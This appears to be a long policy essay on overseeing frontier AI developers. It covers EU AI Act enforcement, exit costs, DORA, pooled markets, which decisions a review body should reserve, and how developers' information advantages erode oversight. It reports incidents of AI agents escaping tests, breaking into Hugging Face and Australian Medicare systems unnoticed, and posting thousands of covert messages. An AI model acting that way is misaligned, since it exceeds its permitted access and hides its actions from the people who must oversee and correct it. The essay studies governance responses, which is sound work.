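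Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. An appeal suspends a decision only if the judges agree, so a withdrawal would normally remain in force during the case. But the judges sometimes find that the Commission had no power to act, as they did in 2024 over the merger of the American firms Illumina and Grail.

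### What the Commission did between August and December 2026

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's hacking incidents before its powers began, Reuters reported on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak reported on 26 August (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

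Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent questions on security to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and questions on copyright and training data to about 20 companies (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The companies in the copyright group had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The security questions covered how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*).

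In October, Virkkunen announced at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. Euronews treated this as the first real test of the Act (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The French technology site KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November (*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

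In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). In the first four months it held its powers, the Commission is known to have used only the first, requesting information, and has announced no evaluation, withdrawal or fine.

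Four months is a short time for a new regulator applying a new law, but the median leader on Epoch's index kept its lead for only about seven weeks, so the company may have replaced a model by the time the Commission orders its withdrawal. The AI Office is also small. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In a report, the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

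### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The two companies may have a good defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (*Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, Springlex's unofficial copy of the law). Some of the summer's hacks happened in internal tests, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

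Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading stretches the Act, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it to customers, and a model that breaks into someone's servers has not been supplied to anyone.

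The Commission's better argument, which Bloomberg's sources also hint at, is that Article 55 of the Act requires providers of advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as of selling them. Both companies already sell such models in the EU, so an escape during a test could be evidence that a company had assessed those risks badly. Even this argument would not work against a developer that kept its best model to itself and sold nothing in Europe.

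### Where an order stops

The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model only from the EU market. In the Act, making a model available means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The company could still sell the model in the United States, use it in its own research and train its successor there.

Companies have limited their compliance to Europe before. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off only in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Companies can also withhold a product from the start. In 2024, Meta said it would not offer the EU its next models that handled images as well as text, because it found the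 rules there too unpredictable.

### What it would cost to leave

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $100 billion, including $15 billion from the EU. After paying to run its models, it keeps 60% of its revenue as profit, which is $60 billion worldwide, $9 billion of it in the EU. The Commission asks it to withdraw its newest model. Wherever it does, customers go back to an older model and profits there fall by a fifth.

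| What the developer does | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Withdraws the model in the EU only | $1.8 billion |
| Ignores the request and pays the maximum fine | $3 billion |
| Leaves the EU altogether | $9 billion |
| Withdraws the model worldwide | $12 billion |

The developer withdraws the model in the EU and keeps selling it everywhere else. Europeans get the protection they asked for only against harms that come from the model's use in Europe. The withdrawal does little to stop criminals from using the model for cyberattacks, since they can attack European hospitals from countries where it is still sold.

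Some measures, however, cannot be limited to Europe. A thief can take a model's weights from any data centre that holds them, so the developer has to protect them everywhere. If better protection costs $2 billion a year, the developer will pay for it, because the fine and the loss of the European market would each cost more. People outside Europe then benefit too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". The Commission's August questions about theft and outside evaluation concerned such measures, so it may have started where it has the most influence.

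If the protection cost $12 billion a year, it would be cheaper to leave the EU market. Ignoring fines and assuming equal profit margins everywhere, a developer will obey a worldwide demand only if doing so costs a smaller share of its total profit than the share it earns in the EU, which is 15% here. Fines make the decision harder to predict. A company might prefer to pay a $3 billion fine than make a $5 billion change, but the Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing.

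In practice, leaving might cost less than the table suggests. A developer short of chips could recover part of the $9 billion by using the chips that had served Europeans to serve customers elsewhere. The Commission would also find it hard to collect a fine from a company that had left, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines and it would have to rely on whatever assets remained in Europe.

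The threat of losing market access is even weaker against a dominant developer, because its European customers could not replace the system. The company could threaten to leave at the first serious demand and wait for those customers to complain to their governments.

### Cloud providers and the banks that use them

The EU supervises some compute providers under another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails. It addresses the problem of a supplier that many of these firms depend on and cannot easily replace.

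The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, first decide which technology suppliers are critical. They consider how many important institutions rely on a supplier, what those institutions use it for, how easily they could switch, and what would happen if it failed. The first list, published in November 2025, names 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA probably covers models that banks use over the internet, though, so the authorities might add a developer if enough banks came to depend on it.

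One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes, for instance to the supplier's security or its use of subcontractors. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it will not, and the overseer can publicly name a supplier that gives no adequate explanation.

The lead overseer can impose penalty payments only on a supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. It cannot fine a supplier for rejecting its advice. The payments can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue would pay at most about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million in total, which is a sixth of the largest fine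 it could face under the AI Act.

As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend use of the service or end their contracts. This gives supervisors leverage over a cloud company in Seattle that might defy them or leave, because a bank in Frankfurt needs its licence and will obey. An international body could use the same method without the host state's consent. It would recommend a change to a developer, and if the developer refused, member governments would tell their own banks, hospitals and ministries to stop using its models.

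The banks may not be able to do without the supplier. DORA requires supervisors to consider whether a suspension would endanger the banks, and no authority is known to have ordered one. DORA partly addresses this dependence by requiring banks to prepare exit plans for the services behind their critical functions. If hospitals and ministries had to keep similar plans for AI, with a tested fallback system, governments could credibly threaten a suspension. Without a fallback, they would be in the same position as the shipping agency before it recognised a second satellite operator.

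Under DORA, the overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier agrees and the host country's authorities do not object. To give the overseer a company it can reach within the EU, DORA forbids financial firms to use a critical supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of its designation. But even a supplier that lost all its European bank customers could continue to train models outside the EU.

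### Pooling markets

If 15% of a developer's revenue gives the EU too little influence, other countries could combine their markets with the EU's. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed this in an October 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

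How much this would achieve depends on what the countries demand. Suppose the pool provides 40% of the invented developer's revenue, and so $24 billion of its profit. If the countries demand only that the developer withdraw the new model from their territory, the developer gives up $4.8 billion there. This protects more people than the EU could alone, but the developer goes on selling the model everywhere else.

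The pool could instead refuse access to any company that sells the model anywhere before it has passed the tests. The developer would then withdraw the model worldwide, at a cost of $12 billion, rather than lose $24 billion by being shut out of the pool's market. If the EU made the same demand alone, the developer would leave the EU market, because that would cost only $9 billion. A larger market can thus determine whether a company complies with demands about its worldwide conduct or leaves. The requirements that LaForge and Orr suggest suit this approach, since a pre-release test examines the same model that the company will sell everywhere.

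Such a pool would be hard to hold together. Once the developer had left, each member would be tempted to invite it back and gain a system its neighbours lacked. The EU can largely prevent this among its own members, because the Commission decides for all of them and can take a disobedient government to court. India and Brazil have no such arrangement with the EU or with each other, and India has so far signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. The pool's members would also have to agree on who decides that a model has failed its tests.

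The United States would probably object as well. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to add to the tension. The US government could respond with tariffs or bar the developer from serving the pool at all, as it did for the whole world in June. LaForge and Orr concede that agreement will be difficult, and cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents. These are not very encouraging, because commitments in all three fields depend heavily on what each state is willing to do. A more realistic start would be a small pool with shared tests and mutual recognition of their results, which could add conditions on access later.

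### Is the AI Act enough?

Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of rogue AI systems, according to the Azerbaijani news site Report. Four days later, Hinton, Bengio and other scientists published their letter asking for an international body.

Her view has some merit. The Commission can already demand documents, inspect a model's weights and order its withdrawal from the market, and no proposed international body is close to having such powers. A new treaty would take years, while the Commission could open an evaluation next month. If the Commission has done little so far, it may need more staff and more determination.

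But the Act is sufficient at most for what companies sell in Europe. The summer's incidents came from tests, which the Commission's official says fall outside the Act until a model escapes. By then the damage may be done. The Act also does not protect people in Kenya or Indonesia, who cannot vote in the EU or ask the Commission to act for them. Virkkunen seems to see some of these limits. According to TVN24, she told reporters that Europe must speed up work on its own models to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones, and predicted that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds. Whether those countries regulate AI would matter much less if the Act were enough.

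## Which decisions are reserved and when review takes place

An international body could step in only after a release, as the European Commission mostly does under the AI Act, or it could require its approval for some decisions in advance. It could not approve every decision, because a large developer makes thousands a week and a body that had to agree to each one would be running the company. Whoever drafts the body's powers therefore has to list the decisions reserved for it and specify when it reviews them.

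### Sorting seven decisions

A decision belongs on the list if the company could not undo it, or if it would cause harm before anyone could step in. The table applies both tests to seven decisions a frontier developer might take.

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | How soon could harm follow? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a price | Yes, within hours | Over months | None |
| Making a routine update | Yes, by restoring the old version | Usually slowly | Afterwards |
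| Refusing a country access | Yes, but not the harm done meanwhile | At once | Notice and a standstill |
| Changing the model's written objectives | Partly, by retraining | Slowly and out of sight | Notice and a standstill |
| Starting a very large training run | Partly, by deleting the model | Possibly before the run ends | Prior approval |
| Using a new model internally for AI research | Hardly | Within weeks, unseen from outside | Prior approval |
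| Releasing model weights | No | Within days | Prior approval |

The company can decide most price changes and updates itself. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatgPT flatter its users excessively, and restored the previous version within days. Reviewers might have caught the problem before release, but they would also have had to examine every harmless update that year.

A company that cuts off a country's access can restore the service in minutes, but that does not undo the effects on a hospital of going days without it. In this case, a standstill (the period in which a company may not carry out a decision under review) would require the company to keep serving the country.

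Developers write a document describing how a model should behave, which OpenAI calls a model spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. The company can reverse a change to the wording at once, but it then has to retrain the model. If a change made the model favour one government's interests, users might not notice for months.

A company can stop a very large training run and delete the result, but a half-trained model may already be worth stealing, and reviewers will find it hard to reject the run once the company has spent billions of dollars on it. Internal use of a model for research is harder to undo. The company can switch the model off, but it keeps the code and ideas the model produced, and outsiders may never hear about them.

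### What two proposals reserve

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note marked as work in progress, lists reserved decisions in detail. In its proposal, a group of states would own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them. The states' board would need a supermajority for "major decisions" and a simple majority for everything else. Major decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to give intellectual property to a private company. They also include constraints on the model's written objectives, for instance to keep it from being loyal to a single country or person. The board would also need a supermajority to decide whether to exclude a would-be member and whether an outside country is in good standing.

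In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project that the US government runs alone. Congress would give a board of technical experts two main powers. The board would approve or reject the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of a new model for particular kinds of research inside the project. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, at checkpoints before and after the main stage of training, before internal use, and before the model got access to more systems or data.

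The two lists hardly overlap. Forethought leaves the project's own training runs off its list, although a larger majority would have to agree on a general policy for scaling up safely. It is also unclear whether "deploy" covers use inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves out weights and written objectives, and she keeps her board away from strategic questions, partly to limit its power. The lists differ because Forethought's proposal is mainly meant to prevent one country from taking control of the technology, while hers is mainly meant to prevent people from losing control of it.

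Neither list includes a company's own decision to cut off a country's access to its models, though under Forethought's plan a country that lost its good standing would also lose access. A body supervising a dominant private developer would need the power to review that decision and most of the decisions on both lists.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that universities and research funders be able to stop military uses of AI research, offers a principle for keeping such a list short. It argues that successful vetoes in other fields restrict a particular step rather than knowledge, as nuclear controls restrict uranium enrichment but not the study of uranium's chemistry. An AI body following this principle would review the start of a training run, but not the ideas researchers explore.

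They also want narrow triggers defined in advance, but these are hard to draft. Their own sample rule on autonomous weapons joins four conditions with "and" and "or" but no brackets. On one reading, an article that merely discussed weapons applications would trigger the veto, although they want to leave publication free. A developer's lawyers would look for this kind of ambiguity.

### Four timings and the effect of silence

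Drafters can choose among four timings for review, and must also decide what happens if the body never rules. A body that is divided or understaffed will often miss deadlines.

| Timing | During the review | If no ruling comes |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The company waits | It goes on waiting |
| Notice with a standstill, silence as consent | The company waits until the deadline | It may go ahead |
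| Notice with a standstill, silence as refusal | The company waits until the deadline | The decision fails |
| Provisional effect | The decision applies | It lapses |
| Annulment afterwards | The decision applies | It stands |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban the largest training runs outright and require prior approval for medium-sized ones. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be present at the data centre and approve each run in writing, and either side could refuse. The treaty's technical body would clear a set of small changes in advance, so that not every adjustment would need a new approval.

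With a notice-and-standstill rule, the company announces its decision and waits for a fixed period before acting on it. Under EU merger law, a merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. This protects companies from slow officials. But if an international review body used the same rule, a deadlock would let every decision through, and a company could exploit the rule by sending fifty notices in the same week.

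If silence means refusal, a deadlocked body blocks every decision it reviews, and a member state that wanted to hurt the company would only have to stall. The deadline still helps the company, because it knows when it can treat the decision as rejected and appeal. This rule suits a release of weights, which can't be undone if it proves a mistake, whereas a mistaken refusal only delays the release. The rule is riskier when a company wants to cut off a country, because a deadlock could force it to keep serving a government that was using the model for cyberattacks.

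In such emergencies, a decision can take effect provisionally and be reviewed afterwards. Article III of the MIRI draft sets up an Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Since each Council member has a veto, either country could end a stricter limit by withholding its approval.

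The article gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and the accompanying notes say that a decision stands only if no member vetoes it. Urgent changes are supposed to last 30 days, but it is unclear whether China or the United States could veto one on the second day, or whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on day 31.

Thirty days may be too long for some decisions. The US government lifted its June order against Anthropic after 18 days, so a rule like MIRI's would have made no difference. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests much shorter steps for halting a training run. Any member of the technical staff could stop the run at once, but might have to justify the halt within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board, so a mistaken halt would usually delay the run by only hours.

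Annulment afterwards lets the company act first. This is fine when it can easily restore the earlier situation, but restoring it can take years.

### Illumina and Grail

In September 2020 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $8 billion for Grail, which was developing blood tests for early cancer (European Commission, *Procedures in Illumina/GRAIL*, 2022). Grail had no revenue anywhere, so the deal fell below every threshold for review in Europe. After a complaint, the Commission invited national authorities to refer the deal to it. France did, and five other countries joined (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024).

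Once the Commission had taken the case, EU law forbade the companies to complete the merger without its approval. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 22 July 2021, but Illumina announced on 18 August that it had completed the purchase anyway (Norton Rose Fulbright's *The European Commission prohibits and plans to unwind Illumina's acquisition of Grail*). This also undermined the US Federal Trade Commission. It had withdrawn its request for a court injunction because it was relying on the EU's ban on completing the merger, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Blocks Illumina/GRAIL* (2022).

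In October 2021 the Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate, and in September 2022 it prohibited the merger. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, the legal maximum of 10% of turnover, for breaking the standstill. That October it gave Illumina 12 months to give up Grail, with a possible three-month extension, according to WilmerHale's *Unprecedented European Commission Order to Unwind an Acquisition* (2023).

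The prospect of a fine had not stopped Illumina from completing the merger. Salomé Cisnal de Ugarte, a competition lawyer, said the companies "opted for the risk of a gargantuan fine, rather than paying a breakup fee" (Chemistry World's *EU and US competition authorities object to firms completing merger without approval*). The order to keep Grail separate was probably more useful. If Illumina had absorbed Grail's laboratories and staff, there might have been no working company left to split off. An AI review body could similarly order a developer to keep an old model running beside its replacement, so that users could go back to it.

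Illumina decided to give up Grail in December 2023, after a US appeals court largely accepted the US regulators' concerns but found a legal error in their order (Fierce Biotech's *EU high court hands Illumina consolation prize*), so the European order was not the only cause. Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024, almost three years after buying it, and kept 14.5% of the shares (Illumina, 2024).

On 3 September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction, because national authorities could not refer a merger that they had no power to review themselves. Three days later the Commission withdrew its prohibition, its fine and its order to unwind the deal (European Commission, *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024), but Illumina did not get Grail back. In April 2026 Grail sued the Commission for damages (Crofts, *Grail seeks EU damages,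 costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*, 2026), seeking €33 million plus interest (MLex, *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal*).

### When a standstill is worth its cost

A standstill prevents this kind of repair work, but it costs something every day, even when the company's decision is sound. It pays if

p × q × L > d × T

where p is the chance that the decision contains a grave error, q the chance that the review catches it, L the loss the error would cause, d the cost of each day's delay, and T the number of days.

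Suppose a developer wants to release a model, with a 1% chance of a grave error that would cause a loss of $50 billion. Each day's delay costs $20 million, so a 14-day standstill costs $280 million. If the review catches every grave error, it saves an average of $500 million (1% of $50 billion), which is more than the delay costs. If it catches only half of them, the saving falls to $250 million and no longer covers the delay. The review breaks even when q, the share of grave errors it catches, is 56%. In practice, q depends largely on how much the reviewers know about the model.

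L should include only the loss that a later reversal could not prevent. If the developer could withdraw the model in time to avoid 90% of the damage, L would fall to $5 billion, and even a perfect review would save only $50 million. Reversible decisions therefore generally do not need a standstill.

More time does not always help either. With these numbers, an extra day is worth its cost only if it raises q by at least four percentage points. If reviewers catch half of the grave errors in the first week and another tenth in the second, they should stop after one week, because the net gain would fall from $110 million to $20 million by the end of the second. A 30-day review, the period in Sahoo and colleagues' sample rules, would cost $600 million here, more than it could ever save.

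The formula leaves out the cost of sound decisions that the body wrongly blocks. If reviewers stop 2% of good releases and each mistake costs $2 billion, the expected cost of reviewing a release rises by nearly $40 million.

It also helps little with the worst catastrophes. Suppose an error could cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. A one in 100,000 chance of such an error would justify the two-week wait even if reviewers caught only a third of them. At one in a million, the wait would not be worthwhile even if reviewers caught them all. Nobody can estimate the risks of a new model that precisely, so whether to impose a standstill to guard against catastrophes depends on judgement about how much caution is reasonable.

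### Would rivals catch up?

Companies will object that review gives their rivals time to catch up, and at present this is a serious concern. A two-week standstill would use up more than a quarter of the typical seven-week lead on Epoch's index. Stopping for two weeks at each of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints would delay a single model by eight weeks. Sahoo and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that 30 to 60 days is modest in research that takes years, but frontier developers do not have years between models.

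How much a review harms the company depends on which decision it must delay. While the company waits to release a finished model, its researchers can work on the next one, so it loses sales but not much progress. The body could also shorten the wait by starting its review while the company is still running its own safety tests. Pausing training or internal use harms the company more because it slows the research itself.

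Sahoo and colleagues give a better answer, that a rule binding everyone puts nobody at a disadvantage. This works only if the rule actually binds the main rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so their treaty starts with both countries. A single two-week standstill would matter little against a rival that far behind.

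The objection is weakest for a dominant developer with no close rivals. Forethought even treats a large lead as a reason to pause, because a project that is far ahead could slow down at dangerous moments, and pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable. However, a company may not know how far ahead it is, since its rivals keep some models to themselves, and it has good reason to understate its lead. If the body shortened the standstill whenever a rival was close, the company would probably claim in every notice that one was.

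### Splitting and renaming decisions

A company can also avoid review by renaming a decision or splitting it into smaller ones. Instead of refusing a country access, it can raise the price there tenfold or say it has run out of computing capacity. It can sell a new model as an update to the old one and describe internal use as testing. It can keep the model's written objectives the same but change the training data that teach the model to follow them.

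The MIRI draft treaty includes some careful defences against evasion. It requires approval for training runs that use more than 10²² floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training runs include fine-tuning and any other process that adjusts a model's parameters, so a developer could not avoid the requirement by calling its training something else. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on a task together. A developer that exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to have been trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove its intentions.

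However, the definitions do not explicitly require successive runs on the same model to be counted together. A company that wanted to use 4 × 10²² operations might therefore train in five stages of 0.8 × 10²² each, all below the threshold. Counting the total training of a model and its predecessors would close this gap. Access restrictions need to be defined by their effects, for example as any measure that cuts a country's use of the model by more than half within a month, whatever reason the company gives.

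No list will cover everything, so the body might also want the power to call in decisions that are not listed. Nine EU countries can already call in mergers that fall below their normal thresholds, and 12 more are due to get such powers, according to MLex. Italy called in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of the AI start-up Run:ai in 2024 and referred it to the Commission. The Commission cleared the deal, but Nvidia asked the EU courts to annul the decision to review it, relying on the Illumina judgment (EUR-Lex). At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*).

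In the Illumina case, the Court of Justice said that companies must easily be able to tell whether a merger needs review, and by whom. A company could object on the same ground to a vague catch-all clause in an AI treaty. The call-in power would be safer if the treaty stated it expressly and gave the body a short deadline, perhaps ten days after the company reports a decision. The company would then have to report many decisions that the body never reviews, including some it would prefer not to disclose.

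## Information: who decides when the developer knows more

A developer that has to report its decisions also writes the reports, and a review body that knows only what those reports contain will approve nearly everything, however strong its formal powers. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide under the rules, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome and often goes to whoever has the information. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) worked out how an overseer can keep all of its formal authority but lose most of its real authority. They wrote mainly about firms, but their examples include a supranational authority and a country under it.

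### The overseer's share of decisions

In their model, an overseer and an operator must choose one of several projects, or none. For an AI developer, the projects might be different ways of releasing a new AI system. At first neither side can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. Both sides then investigate, and each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The overseer learns everything with probability E, and the operator with probability e.

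An informed overseer picks the project it likes best. If only the operator is informed, it proposes its own favourite, and the overseer accepts because the proposal is, on average, better for the overseer than no project. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The rules give every decision to the overseer, but in practice the overseer chooses in a share E of cases and the operator in a share (1 − E)e.

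A developer knows its own systems well, so suppose it is informed in 90% of cases (e = 0.9). If the overseer is informed in 20% of cases (E = 0.2), the developer decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them. If the overseer raises E to 0.6, the developer still decides 36%.

This assumes that the operator goes on investigating as hard as before, but it has less reason to. Its knowledge helps it only when the overseer is uninformed, because an informed overseer ignores its proposal. Let b be the operator's benefit from its favourite project, β the fraction of b that it gets from the overseer's favourite, and g(e) the cost of its effort. The operator can expect

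Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

and it increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when g′(e) = (1 − E)b. As E rises, the right-hand side falls, so closer checking makes the operator investigate less.

Suppose the cost of effort rises with its square, at a rate that makes e equal to 0.9 when E is 0.2. Then e = 1.125 × (1 − E), and raising E to 0.6 cuts e to 0.45. In the table, the overseer gets 100 from its own favourite project and an average of either 50 or 90 from the operator's.

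| | E = 0.2 | E = 0.6, operator's effort unchanged | E = 0.6, operator's effort falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Operator decides | 72% | 36% | 18% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 8% | 4% | 22% |
| Value to the overseer if the operator's favourite is worth 50 | 56 | 78 | 69 |
| Value to the overseer if the operator's favourite is worth 90 | 85 | 92 | 76 |

When the two sides want different things, closer checking still benefits the overseer, but the gain is 13 instead of 22. When they want nearly the same thing, closer checking leaves the overseer worse off (76 instead of 85), even before the cost of paying inspectors.

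A developer needs to understand its own models to sell them, so it will keep studying them even if a review body might overrule it. The risk of being overruled is more likely to reduce effort on work that a company does mainly so that it can choose its own method, such as inventing a better safety test. Aghion and Tirole also say that this effect disappears when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax fraud. In those cases, closer checking makes people behave better. A review body can therefore check as closely as it likes whether a developer has guarded its model weights or run the tests it promised, but it should be more careful about choosing between options that only the developer could have found.

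### When the operator can mislead

The operator in this model is rather honest. It admits when it knows nothing, and the overseer never loses, on average, by accepting its proposals. The operator also cannot obstruct the overseer's investigation, so E depends only on how hard the overseer works. A real developer keeps the logs, owns the machines and employs the witnesses, so it can lower E by withholding access to them.

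The operator can also leave the overseer with false beliefs, which the model does not allow for. An overseer that has read a misleading file thinks it is informed, and its decision counts towards the 60% in the table, even though the operator made that decision by choosing what went into the file.

A company that never lies may still have good reason to withhold information. Aghion and Tirole show that an operator under someone else's authority gains from a better-informed overseer only if the overseer's favourite project would give it a large enough share of the benefit it would get from its own. That share must exceed the probability that the operator is itself informed. If a developer has a 90% chance of being informed, it will volunteer information only when the overseer's favourite project would give it more than 90% of what its own would. In their basic model, an operator whom nobody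 can overrule always gains from sharing what it knows. Giving a body the power to overrule a company can therefore reduce the information the body receives.

If the overseer instead refused whatever it did not understand, as under a rule that silence means refusal, it would turn down or never receive a workable proposal in 80% of cases at E = 0.2, and in 40% even at E = 0.6. These cases would include many projects that would have done no harm.

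Refusing approval has the advantage of making the company explain itself. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if some projects are harmful and the overseer can verify the evidence it receives, it can withhold approval until the company has ruled out the harmful ones. A safety case works in much the same way. The company still chooses among the harmless projects, but the overseer avoids the worst outcome without having to learn everything. If the overseer cannot verify the evidence, though, the company will write an equally persuasive safety case for a dangerous release.

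The threat of refusal also has to be credible. Suppose a good release does 1 unit of good and a harmful one does 200 units of harm. An overseer that can't tell them apart should refuse when more than one release in 201 is harmful. If harmful releases are rarer than that, refusing every time does more damage than approving every time, and the company can expect the overseer to approve. Urgency makes this more likely, because an overseer that loses something with each day of delay will check less before approving.

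International bodies are also prone to free-riding. When several overseers share the benefits of good oversight, each has less reason to contribute to it and may leave the work to the others. A body whose member states each sent a part-time delegate could easily know less about the developer than one with a small permanent staff.

### Inspections and complaints

An overseer can raise E by looking for problems itself or by waiting for someone to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On patrol, the US Congress examines a sample of a federal agency's work, whether or not anyone has objected. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency is doing and object to it, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers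 alarms, because patrols take up time examining work that nobody objects to. A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore have more control than it appears to.

Neither method guarantees the truth. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute among scholars about delegation. Some think that officials use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating to them amounts to abdication. Others think that oversight is enough to prevent this. Complainants can mislead too. A rival wanting to delay a developer's release could report an imaginary danger, so a review body would need to ask for evidence and penalise people who invent it.

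Complaints work best when the victim notices the harm. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems in July, and it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to the American news site Common Dreams.

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed any sensitive personal data, Biometric Update reports. The agent had apparently got in during June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August and did not tell the government until September. For nearly three months, Australia could not complain about the access because it did not know about it.

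An inspector at OpenAI might not have helped much before August, since the company did not know either. A company's records show only what it has noticed and written down. The delay between August and September is easier to fix. European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. An AI treaty could set a similar deadline for telling a foreign government that a model has entered its systems.

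Developers miss other things as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff limited use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access. An inspector who had read only the test results would have approved the model. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

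Many of a developer's most important decisions, such as using a new model for its own research, have no outside victim who could complain in time. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board argues that a body that responds only to individual cases, after the harm is done, is too slow for AI.

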